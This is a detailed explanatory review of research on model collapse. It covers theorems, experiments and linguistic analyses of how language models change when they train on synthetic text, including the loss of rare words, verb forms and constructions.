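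They also simulated loops without a guaranteed share of human text, using ten samples per generation. Training on output from several recent models delayed but did not prevent collapse to a single token. When each generation instead drew its ten samples from the human text and all earlier models, only one of 100 runs collapsed to a single token within 500 generations.

### Scaling laws with missing tails

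Even a single round of training on synthetic text can limit what a student model learns, because the teacher model that generates the text may never produce the rare material. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob and colleagues described this as a change in the scaling law. The effect is easy to reproduce with a student that learns each fact the first time it appears in the training text.

Suppose a fact's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its rank, so the second most common fact occurs a quarter as often as the most common. The student's error is the probability that a question concerns a fact it hasn't seen. With *T* training examples from people, this error is about 0.69/√*T*, so quadrupling the amount of text halves it.

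Now suppose that the teacher knows only the 1,000 most common facts. The rarer facts together account for about 0.06% of questions, and the student gets these wrong however many examples it receives from this teacher. This matters little while the training set is small, so the teacher's text is almost as useful as human text at first. After roughly 350,000 examples, the facts the teacher doesn't know cause about as many errors as those the student has missed by chance, and more synthetic text can reduce only the errors due to chance.

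The result assumes that frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, and that the student model memorises without generalising. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, *A Tale of Tails* also concludes that enough human text in the mixture can overcome the limit, but that no amount of purely synthetic text can restore the original scaling law.

### Strong collapse from a small synthetic share

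Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) proved in *Strong Model Collapse* that a fixed synthetic share, even one of 1%, can stop larger training sets from improving a model. This seems to contradict the result that accumulating data avoids collapse even as the synthetic share approaches 100%.

Their theorem concerns linear regression on a mixture of two datasets. The human data follows one linear equation and the synthetic data follows a slightly different one. As the total amount of data grows, both the synthetic share *p*₂ and the typical mismatch between the equations stay fixed. With unlimited data, the fitted equation lands a fraction *p*₂ of the way from the human equation to the synthetic one. The extra squared error is therefore about

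*p*₂² × (expected squared mismatch).

The extra error is above zero unless the synthetic share or the mismatch goes to zero. "Strong" means that more data cannot remove this error, though it may still be small. At a share of 1%, it is one ten-thousandth of the squared mismatch. If the synthetic numbers in the example of the mean were off by one standard deviation *s*, the extra error would be *s*²/10,000, equal to the sampling error of 10,000 human numbers. A developer with 1,000 numbers would hardly notice it, but a developer with a billion would have gained very little from the numbers after the first 100,000 or so.

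In their proof, Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so human text on the wrong subject could have the same effect. They also analysed a simplified neural network and found that when the mismatch is significant, the damage is generally greater in larger networks. This trend can reverse once a network has more parameters than training examples, although the damage does not disappear.

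The two theorems are compatible because both describe error that stops improving as data accumulates. In the example of the mean, the collection holds 100*n* numbers after 100 generations of accumulation. If people had produced all of them, the error would be a hundredth of the one-round error, but it is 1.63 times the one-round error. Dohmatob and colleagues call this lack of improvement collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not, because they reserve the word for error that grows without limit.

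The theorems also make different assumptions about the quality of the synthetic data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the mismatch stays the same however much data there is. In the accumulating loop, the synthetic data is wrong only because the earlier models had limited samples, so a larger first batch of human data makes every later batch more accurate. For this reason, models fitted by maximum likelihood can avoid collapse under accumulation even as the human share of the data approaches zero, as Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved in *When Models Don't Collapse*.

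That proof relies on standard technical conditions, similar to those under which maximum-likelihood estimates become accurate and normally distributed in large samples. Barzilai and Shamir also constructed cases that violate some of these conditions, where collapse can occur arbitrarily quickly even though the original data remains in the training set. Accumulating data therefore does not guarantee protection from collapse for every kind of model, and nobody has proved that large neural networks meet the conditions.

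### One outside data point per generation

The preprint *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Di Sarra and colleagues, 2025), published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, proves that a single outside data point in each generation is enough to prevent collapse in exponential families. When each model is fitted by maximum likelihood only to the previous model's output, the averages that define it have no tendency to rise or fall. They change at random until they reach an extreme value, such as a frequency of zero, from which they cannot return without outside data.

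Borkar (2025), in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, similarly found two kinds of long-run behaviour, depending on whether an outside source contributes any samples, however few.

Jangjoo and colleagues also considered fitting methods that include a prior, an assumption about which parameter values are plausible. Some priors can prevent collapse without outside data, but not all do. In one of their examples, a prior that favours small values still leaves the model stuck at zero.

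The same example shows how little a single data point may help. It uses the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts such as how often a word occurs in a text. Let the true average be *θ* occurrences per text, and let each generation train on many synthetic texts and *m* human ones. In the long run, the squared error of the estimated average is about *θ*/(2*m*), regardless of the number of synthetic texts. With one human text per generation, the model is only as accurate as an average over two human texts. If each generation trains on about 200 texts, this squared error is 100 times the one-round error, which agrees with the formula for a fixed human share.

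The consequences are worse for rare words. If a word occurs on average once in 100 texts and each generation includes one human text, the long-run distribution that Jangjoo and colleagues derived implies that the model's estimate of the word's frequency is below a tenth of the true value about 89% of the time. Occasional bursts of overuse bring the average back to the correct value. The word never disappears for good, so the loop has not collapsed in their sense, but a reader would seldom see the word.

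King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) said that one outside data point could prevent collapse "in all cases". The proof supports this for exponential families, and the researchers found a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network. The proof does not cover large language models, which have far more parameters relative to their data than the theory assumes. The team hopes to test the principle on larger networks.

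### Loops with several models

On the web, models learn from one another's output as well as from their own. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. Sources that never change, such as a supply of human data or a model its developer no longer updates, are stable. Wu and colleagues say a model has collapsed if its error becomes much larger than the error from training on the same amount of human data.

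They proved that the pattern of arrows determines which models collapse. A model can train entirely on synthetic data and remain accurate if all its sources trace back, directly or through other models, to stable ones. But if any of its sources is a model in a loop that gets no data from a stable source, the model's own error also grows, whatever else it learns from. The proof covers linear regression and, for large samples, a wide range of other statistical models. It assumes that all the models are meant to learn the same distribution, which is only roughly true of models that different companies train for different users and languages.

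## When do language models degrade on synthetic text, and when do they not?

Language models became much worse in experiments where each generation learned only from the previous generation's output. When the original text stayed in the training set, they declined slowly or not at all, and adding a moderate share of rephrased text made training faster.

### Nine generations of Wikipedia text

Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. They then used the fine-tuned model to produce a synthetic collection of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and so on for nine generations. They ran the series five times.

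Without any of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62. This erased about a quarter to a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. The decline is more obvious in the generated text. Given a passage about the design of medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant description of church architecture. The fifth-generation model wrote a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

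In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original human text, and perplexity rose only slightly. This version also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the human text may not be the only reason the rise was small.

Their way of generating text probably sped up the decline. They used beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once (here five) and keeps the most probable. Beam search rarely produces the unlikely words that random sampling sometimes does, so much of the tail can disappear in the first round. The generated text also contained many repeated phrases. When the researchers penalised repetition to test whether it was causing the collapse, the models became even worse.

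### Keeping the original text

Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained a new model from scratch in every generation, which is practical only with small models and simple text. They used models with 9 million to 126 million parameters and TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of children's stories simple enough for such models to imitate coherently. After each generation, the newest model wrote another collection of the same size, which either replaced the existing stories or was added to them. The table shows perplexity on stories outside the training set, calculated from the published losses.

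| Model | 1st generation | 4th, accumulation | 4th, replacement | 10th, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 7.8 | 7.0 | 15.2 | not tested |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 6.7 | 5.8 | 12.4 | not tested |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | not tested |

At the normal temperature of 1, replacing the data each generation raised perplexity by roughly 70% to 95% in four generations. When the data accumulated instead, the fourth model was slightly better than the first at every size. At a temperature of 0.3, a model writes mostly its most likely words. Models trained only on such text soon became useless, but it did no measurable harm when the original stories stayed in the training data.

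Larger training sets explain only part of the advantage of accumulation. When the researchers replaced the old data but let the synthetic set grow as large as the accumulated one, the fourth GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 8.8. That is better than the 10.9 with a synthetic set of fixed size, but still well above the 5.7 under accumulation.

The improvement under accumulation is also less impressive than it looks, because the fourth model trained on four times as much text as the first. In a version with only a fifth of the stories, adding synthetic stories did no harm, but repeating the originals helped more. Accumulation lowered perplexity from 12.9 to 9.8 by the fourth generation, while a first-generation model that went through the original stories three times reached 7.3.

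This experiment used no human text, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. It is good evidence for keeping the original data, whatever that data is. But children's stories written by two chatbots have a much thinner tail than web text, so the experiment gives little information about rare language.

Accumulation also requires more computation with each generation, because the tenth model has to process ten times as much data as the first. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, tested a way to limit this computation, in which the pool keeps growing but every generation trains on a sample of fixed size. They compared it with replacement and full accumulation in two statistical estimation problems and in fine-tuning language models. Replacement led to collapse in all three tasks, and full accumulation kept the error on test data stable. With fixed-size samples,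 the error rose slowly.

The slow rise is understandable because, when each round adds as much synthetic text as there was original text, a random sample contains on average 10% original text after nine rounds and 1% after 99. A developer who keeps all the human text but trains on a random sample of everything is therefore only partly protected against degradation.

### One round of pretraining

Developers who generate training text on purpose usually mix it with web pages and pretrain a new model once, rather than running such loops. Kang and colleagues studied this practice with models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The experiments took more than 100,000 hours of processor time. They took web text from Common Crawl and generated synthetic text with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They then measured how well each new model predicted human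 text from 14 English collections and Wikipedia.

They trained models on each type of synthetic text alone and on mixtures of each type with web text. The table compares the results for 1-billion-parameter models with those from training on web text alone.

| Type of synthetic text | 100% synthetic | 67% synthetic | 33% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased web pages | no clear advantage | better | better |
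| Textbook-style | much worse | worse | better after about 20 billion tokens |

With large amounts of training text, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web pages alone. In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. The best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% for small models and small datasets, and rose as models and datasets grew.

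The comparison favours synthetic text in one respect, because the web pages were unfiltered. Rephrasing removes clutter and broken sentences, so a developer who filtered the pages first might gain less from it. The result is still hard to reconcile with the claim, repeated in Xie and Hu's review, that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* makes a version of that claim, but Kang and colleagues note that its language experiment used a 124-million-parameter model and simple stories.

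Kang and colleagues' textbook results only partly fit theories of collapse, which explain the higher error but not its timing. In *A Tale of Tails*, missing rare facts limit a student model only once the training set is large. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, textbook-style text did the most harm when there was little training data, and the 33% mixture overtook web text with more data. A simpler explanation is that textbook chapters differ from most of the test material in style and subject, and that a model needs a certain amount of ordinary text before it can benefit from them.

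Model size gives more reason for caution. When Kang and colleagues increased the number of parameters and kept the training text at 50 billion tokens, high shares of synthetic text became less useful. Their fitted curves predict that large models trained only on rephrased text would do worse than models trained on web pages. Using a larger model to generate the synthetic text did not always help either. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was more useful than text from a 3-billion one, but text from a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse.

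Zhu, Cheng and colleagues report a less favourable result in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (ICML 2025). They also pretrained models on mixtures with different shares of synthetic text, and performance fell as the share rose. They found that certain short word sequences were far too common in the synthetic text.

The two studies conflict only if all synthetic text has the same effect. Kang and colleagues found that a 67% share of synthetic text helped when it consisted of rephrased pages but hurt when it consisted of textbooks, so a correlation with the overall share may not apply to every way of producing text. The quality of the human text matters too, since synthetic text can help more when it replaces messy web pages than when it replaces good prose. Zhu and colleagues also improved their models with human text in which a program had changed only some of the words.

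### Skills that improve and skills that decline

Average error can stay flat while a model gets better at some things and worse at others. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, where a model wrote exercises for its own further training. In each of five rounds, the model produced questions, a stronger model (GPT-5 mini) checked and corrected the answers, and the researchers added 500 of the resulting exercises to the existing human and synthetic ones. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the whole collection.

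To see which skills changed, they borrowed a method from educational testing. A language model first labelled each question in a set of school mathematics problems with the skills it requires. The method assumes that a student who has mastered every skill a question requires will answer correctly 90% of the time, and any other student 10% of the time. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how likely the student is to have mastered each skill.

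After training on accumulated synthetic exercises, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved in areas where it was already strong, such as handling data and money, but got worse in areas where it was weak, including algebra and scheduling. Luo and colleagues call this a polarisation of competence. They found a similar pattern in physics, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. A plausible reason is that a model that writes its own exercises mostly writes the kinds it can already do.

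The skill scores are rough, as the researchers acknowledge, because no expert checked the labels and the 90% and 10% figures are assumptions. The test scores are more solid. The researchers tried two common ways of generating exercises on five models, and compared the results with training on the human exercises alone:

| Model | Untrained | Human exercises only | Human plus synthetic, two methods |
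|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 and 71.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 and 46.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 and 43.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 and 57.7 |

The figures are average percentages of correct answers on four tests, and "untrained" means before this extra training. No model scored lower after the training than before it. But in all ten cases the synthetic exercises reduced the benefit of the human ones, even though a stronger model had corrected the answers. The differences are below one percentage point, so the fact that all ten are in the same direction is stronger evidence than their size.

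However, when Luo and colleagues aimed the new questions at a model's weak skills and selected those of suitable difficulty, scores on all four tests rose through nine generations, though the gains shrank. The improvement also relied on GPT-5 mini for correct answers, so it does not show that a model can improve indefinitely on its own.

A related worry is that synthetic text might reinforce a model's systematic errors. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested this in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, using a task in which a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Models often wrongly predict that the second sentence follows when it only reuses words from the first. For example, "The judge praised the lawyer" does not follow from "The judge was praised by the lawyer". The MultiNLI test set contains ordinary examples, while HANS contains many designed to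 expose this error.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write examples in the style of MultiNLI. They then used up to 73,080 of these synthetic examples to train other copies, which had already been trained on 0 to 391,722 human examples. They expected scores to rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS, but this happened clearly for only one of the six starting points. In most settings, extra human examples raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than synthetic ones did, but the gap was smaller than the researchers had feared.

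The researchers' counts of word overlap may explain this. Among examples where the second sentence follows from the first, the share whose second sentence only reused words from the first was 3.9% in the synthetic data and 1.6% in the human data. But such overlap also became more common where the second sentence does not follow. Answering "yes" whenever there was full overlap would therefore have been right about 92% of the time in the synthetic data, little more than the roughly 90% in the human data. When the researchers built a synthetic set in which overlap always meant "yes", accuracy on test examples where overlap is misleading fell towards zero. A strong enough bias in the teacher can therefore do serious damage, but this teacher's bias was too weak. The experiment covered one round, one task and one kind of model.

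### Several models that learn from one another

A new model trained on web text learns from the output of many earlier models. This mixture might preserve more variety than the output of a single model would if the earlier models make different errors, but models that all learn from the same pool of text might become more alike.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested the first possibility in a single round. They took about 15,000 questions with human answers and had models write new answers. A Llama model wrote all the answers in one version, and four models from different companies wrote the answers in the other. They fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on each version and on the human answers.

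Fine-tuning on text from several sources lowered both models' perplexity on human answers. Fine-tuning on text from Llama alone left the 70-billion-parameter model's perplexity about the same, and the 8-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with the mixture.

The paper also reports how predictable the fine-tuned models' answers were to the original model. Low perplexity here means the answers stay close to what the original model would have written, which is a sign of narrowness.

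| Fine-tuning data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from Llama only | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Answers from four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| Human answers | 2.68 | 2.41 |

In this table, each model learned from teachers of roughly its own size. Using four teachers instead of one narrowed the gap to human answers by less than a tenth. Because the single teacher was the same model as the student, part of this benefit may come from learning from a different model's text, and a single teacher from another company might have provided much of the same benefit.

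*LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) examines the second possibility with a miniature internet. This internet began with 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies (7 positive, 7 neutral and 6 negative). At each step, three models, one from an American company, one from a Chinese company and one from a French company, each read a random half of the posts and wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin. The program added these sentences to the pool of posts. After 60 steps, about 90% of the pool was synthetic.

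The models' answers became much more alike. A measure of how far apart their answers were in meaning fell from over 20 to about 5, and each model's answers also varied less from one attempt to the next. However, this happened without further training. The models only read the posts before answering, and their parameters stayed the same. Part of the convergence may also be due to sample size. Each model read 10 posts at the start and about 100 at the end, and two large random samples from the same pool of posts resemble each other more than two small ones do, whoever wrote them.

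On the web, several models train on one another's output over several generations, and neither experiment tests this. Wu and colleagues' theory is still the best guide to that case. In it, the outcome depends on whether each loop of models receives data from a stable source.

### Is the alarm an artefact of discarding human text?

Gerstgrasser and colleagues think that the most alarming results depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers discard old text. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and each set presumably included old human text. Performance did not fall sharply in any of the language-model loops described above while the original text stayed in the training data. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept a tenth of it. Even the accumulation experiment was harsher than normal practice,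 because the researchers added every synthetic story without checking its quality, whereas developers select what they use.

Researchers who see a threat can accept all of this and still have a strong case, because stable averages do not guarantee that rare material survives. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved broad differences such as gender, but the later models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger for language. It adds that a student model may match its teacher model's style but be less accurate, and that developers often notice this only through targeted tests.

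Old human text also protects only partly, because it contains no new events, expressions or discoveries. Developers depend on recent pages for those, and synthetic text is harder to separate out there. Shumailov and colleagues therefore expect companies that collected web data before chatbots became common to have an advantage. The rate at which synthetic text is added may also matter. In an earlier image experiment by Martínez and colleagues, quality seems to have collapsed even though earlier data was kept, but only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the collection already contained. At that rate, the original data makes up 1/27 of the collection after three rounds.

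The evidence on average performance favours the sceptics of model collapse. They have shown much less about whether rare material survives, because they mainly measured average error. Both sides recommend keeping real human text in the training data, which van Duijn and colleagues call the standard remedy.

### From small loops to frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable models of their time, have kept improving since 2022, while synthetic text spread across the web and became a standard part of training data. This rules out the prediction that synthetic text would soon make new models useless. Synthetic text may still have done some harm, because developers also used more computing power and better training methods over the same years, which could have outweighed it. No one has published a frontier model trained with the same resources on human text alone, so the effect can't be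 measured by direct comparison.

Because the researchers changed little else, the small experiments show that replacing the original data with synthetic text does harm and that keeping the original data prevents most of that harm. The effect also occurs in larger models. Luo and colleagues adapted the Wikipedia experiment to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is 64 times as large as OPT-125m, and perplexity again rose in each of five generations.

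These experiments are much less useful for predicting how fast a large model would decline. In the TinyStories experiment, replacement harmed larger models less, raising perplexity by about 93% in the 12-million-parameter Llama model and about 70% in the 126-million one. By contrast, Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text, though they caution that their trends need testing above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The number of generations is also uncertain. A company that has trained a new base model every year since ChatGPT appeared has completed only about four rounds, each of which included plenty of older human text.

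Larger datasets should reduce some causes of collapse more than others. An expression that occurs once in the 470 million tokens of TinyStories can easily be lost by chance. At the same frequency, it would occur more than 20,000 times in 10 trillion tokens, so chance would almost never remove it. But if a teacher model's temperature setting or preference training suppresses the expression, generating more text from that teacher will not restore it. Tests of mathematics or programming would probably not reveal the loss.

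## Which features of a language disappear, and which become more common?

Average scores can hide the loss of rare language, so some researchers count words and constructions in the generated text instead. They find that vocabulary shrinks and regular verb forms replace irregular ones. In some experiments, stock expressions such as "however" and "moreover" become more common. Researchers disagree about whether a feature disappears because it is rare or because it is grammatically complex.

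### Words, structure and meaning

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), Guo, Shang and colleagues were the first to measure variety in words, sentence structure and meaning together. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a Meta model with 350 million parameters, to summarise news, complete scientific abstracts and write stories. They fine-tuned the first model on human text. In each of the next five rounds, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-350M only on the previous model's output.

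The score for words is the number of different three-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences. The score for structure is the average difference between sentences' grammatical relations, as mapped by a parser. The score for meaning is the average difference between sentences' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a sentence is about. Higher scores mean more variety.

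| Task | Measure | Human text | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | words | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | structure | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | words | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | structure | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | words | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| | structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| | meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

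Variety of meaning barely changed, but the texts became less and less coherent. In the stories, variety of structure fell by more than half between rounds 1 and 6. Most of their loss of word variety came earlier, in the output of a model that had not been trained on any synthetic stories. The later rounds removed less than six more points.

The researchers conclude that creative tasks are affected most, which is true of structure but not of words. Between rounds 1 and 6, the word score fell by 13% in stories, 28% in news summaries and 39% in abstracts. The sampling settings may explain this, because a low top-p removes most unlikely words, and the researchers set it to 0.9 for stories, 0.5 for abstracts and 0.1 for news.

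Common features can also become overrepresented. Abstracts in computational linguistics often include a link to the code or data, and by the fifth round a model filled much of one abstract with such links.

Making fresh human stories about a fifth of the training text in every round slowed the decline only slightly. Shumailov and colleagues had found that a 10% human share kept perplexity almost stable, so enough human text to maintain average prediction accuracy may still be too little to preserve variety. Discarding the 20% of synthetic stories with the lowest scores for linguistic acceptability sped up the decline, probably because this filter favoured ordinary phrasing.

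### Collapse as iterated learning

Sampling error alone would not favour a regular verb form over an equally common irregular one. The theory of iterated learning predicts that learners' small preferences, such as one for regular forms, decide which forms survive. Researchers developed the theory to explain how human languages change as each generation learns from the one before. They often test it with chains of people in which each person learns from the previous person's answers. In one experiment, people learned a relationship between two quantities, and the chains settled on a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relationship they had started with.

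Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that in a chain of ideal learners who share the same initial assumptions, the output eventually reflects those assumptions and not the original data. Suppose that a corpus contains "dreamed" and "dreamt" equally often, and that each model raises the odds of the regular form by a fifth. After one generation, "dreamed" makes up 55% of uses, which few readers would notice. After ten generations, its odds are 1.2¹⁰, or about 6 to 1, and its share is 86%.

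*Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, a letter by Smith, Kirby and colleagues (2024), connected the collapse experiment of Shumailov and colleagues with research on cultural evolution. *Nature* published the letter two months after it published the experiment. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, by Dongxin Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), then tested the connection on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters.

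The researchers started with 50,000 passages of mostly human text. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations, and they fine-tuned the original base model on them. Because every generation started from the same base model, changes could pass from one generation to the next only through the text. This matches the theory, in which every learner begins with the same assumptions. They repeated each series five times.

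In Llama 2's output, irregular English verb forms became 42.7% less common. Rare forms disappeared first, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation, whereas "went" lasted until the tenth. Regular forms also became more common in German and Turkish. The German examples include *backte* for *buk* ("baked"), a change that many German speakers have already made.

The researchers also tracked 50 English constructions and recorded the last generation in which each kept more than half of its original variety score.

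| Type of construction | Example | Average last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse | "No," said Mary. | 3.1 |
| Pragmatic | It was Mary who called. | 4.2 |
| Morphological | The window was opened. | 6.1 |
| Syntactic | Mary opened the window. | 8.7 |

Constructions that depend on context or emphasis disappeared before basic sentence patterns. Ordinary theories of collapse predict that rare material disappears first, and the constructions at the top of the table are rare. Across all 50 constructions, frequency and survival had a correlation of 0.73. The rarest quarter kept 32% of their original variety and the most common quarter 88%. Dongxin Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary theories can't explain the order of loss, but their argument assumes that those theories predict everything degrades equally.

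The researchers also compared the models with people. In both, more frequent forms were less likely to be lost, with similar slopes of −8.0 for the models and −7.2 for people. The reported R² of 0.94 measures how well a straight line fits the models' data, not how closely the models match people.

### A rise and fall in compositionality

Iterated learning makes a more distinctive prediction about compositionality, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. For example, "Anna sent a letter to Paul" and "The landlord sent a bill to the tenant" both describe a sender, a thing and a receiver, in the same order. In experiments with people, a language becomes easier to learn as it passes from one learner to the next, but if the learners don't need to communicate with it, it eventually becomes too simple to express much. Chains of learners who also had to communicate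 produced compositional languages.

If the same is true of language models, compositionality should first rise, as the text becomes more regular, and then fall. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between meaning and structure, the compositionality of Llama 2's output rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Scores on a separate test, in which the models translated new sentences into logical notation, followed the same pattern.

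The early rise in compositionality might mean that the models had cleaned up messy web text. To rule this out, Dongxin Guo and colleagues started another series from artificial text with completely regular grammar. Compositionality still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. This rise is half the standard deviation between the three human collections that the researchers used for comparison, so it is weak evidence against the clean-up explanation.

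The filtering experiment is more convincing. In one version, a larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could use it to answer questions, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary would preserve its meaning. The researchers kept the 70% with the highest scores. In another version, they kept a random 70%.

| After ten generations | No filter | Random filter | Task-based filter |
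|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality (0.41 at the start) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy in logical notation (0.34 at the start) | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Share of verb forms that are regular (0.62 at the start) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Both filters removed the same amount of text, so the benefit must come from which passages were removed. The result held when a model from another company did the scoring. Dongxin Guo and colleagues interpret the task-based filter as a substitute for the need to communicate. The filter could also work by removing incoherent passages, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Yanzhu Guo and colleagues' filter, which worsened the results, selected for acceptable grammar instead of usable content.

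### What a falling Zipf exponent means

The study's evidence that vocabulary narrowed includes a fall in the Zipf exponent, which actually points the other way. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the word at rank *r* has a frequency proportional to

1/*r*ᵅ,

where α is the exponent. With an exponent of 1, the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common. With a lower exponent, frequency falls more slowly down the list, so common words dominate less.

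Over ten generations, Llama 2's Zipf exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82, and the number of different words in its output fell from 28,412 to 14,209. If the fitted curves held for the whole vocabulary, the 100 most common words would have made up about 57% of the text at the start and 30% at the end. A word picked at random from the final text would have been harder to guess, even though the vocabulary was smaller.

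The loss of half the vocabulary is good evidence of narrowing. The exponent measures how evenly a text uses the remaining words, and it could fall whether the vocabulary became richer or poorer.

### More connectives, fewer questions

In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) measured individual features in a different kind of loop. Liu used five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters: GPT-2, three Pythia models and one of Meta's OPT models. In each generation, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them, starting from its latest parameters, with no human text added. Changes therefore carried forward through both the text and the parameters.

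Liu chose 17 features in advance and gave each a structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations it requires. Words such as "however" have a depth of 0 because a writer can insert them almost anywhere. The table shows how GPT-2's output changed after ten rounds of training on its own text.

| Depth | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | discourse markers such as "however" (+126%), hedges such as "perhaps" (+44%), em dashes (+29%) | exclamation marks (−99%) |
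| 1 | regular past tense (+80%), sentences that open with "and" or "but" (+19%) | colons (−65%), semicolons (−64%), quotation marks (−15%), coordination (−14%) |
| 2 | adverbial clauses (+2%) | question marks (−92%), parentheses (−57%), passives (−56%), irregular past tense (−52%), relative clauses (−28%) |
| 3 | none | subjunctives (−53%) |

Liu's structural depth hypothesis proposes that deeper features decline faster. The suggested reason is that a model has to make several correct choices in a row to produce a deep structure. If each choice succeeds with probability *p*, a structure with *d* choices succeeds with probability *p*ᵈ. The model then writes too few of these structures, and the next round of training makes them rarer still.

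Liu argues that surface markers such as discourse markers would become more common because sampling introduces them into the training text and each round of training then reinforces them. GPT-2 wrote 1.60 discourse markers per 1,000 tokens under random sampling, compared with 0.08 when it always picked the most likely token.

Common measures of complexity did not show the losses. The parse trees of GPT-2's sentences became 45% deeper on average, words became 25% longer, and the number of embedded clauses per sentence rose by a third. Liu describes the resulting prose as long chains of formal phrases with little real subordination. Part of the contradiction arises because Liu counted embedded clauses per sentence but individual features per token, and the sentences had become longer.

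### Rarity or depth?

To compare the two explanations, Liu ranked the features by how fast they declined and measured how well this ranking correlated with depth and with frequency, where 1 would be full agreement. Across the five models, the speed of decline had a correlation of 0.54 with depth and only 0.23 with frequency. The correlation with depth was still 0.49 after correcting for frequency, which is the best evidence that depth matters independently of frequency.

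For GPT-2 alone, the correlation with depth was 0.37 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). Liu points out that with only 17 features, a real effect could easily miss significance in a single model. The correlation was significant in the other four models. But three further GPT-2 series, each six generations long, gave correlations between 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.42 for the main series at the same stage. When Liu trained GPT-2 on fresh human text instead, no feature changed much and the correlation was 0.04. This control shows that the model's own text caused the changes, but it is weaker evidence on whether depth determined their order.

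According to the subtitle of Liu's paper, deep syntax dies. This is also less true of the larger models than of GPT-2. The table gives the average change in features at each depth.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
| Pythia, 410 million | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
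| Pythia, 2.8 billion | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

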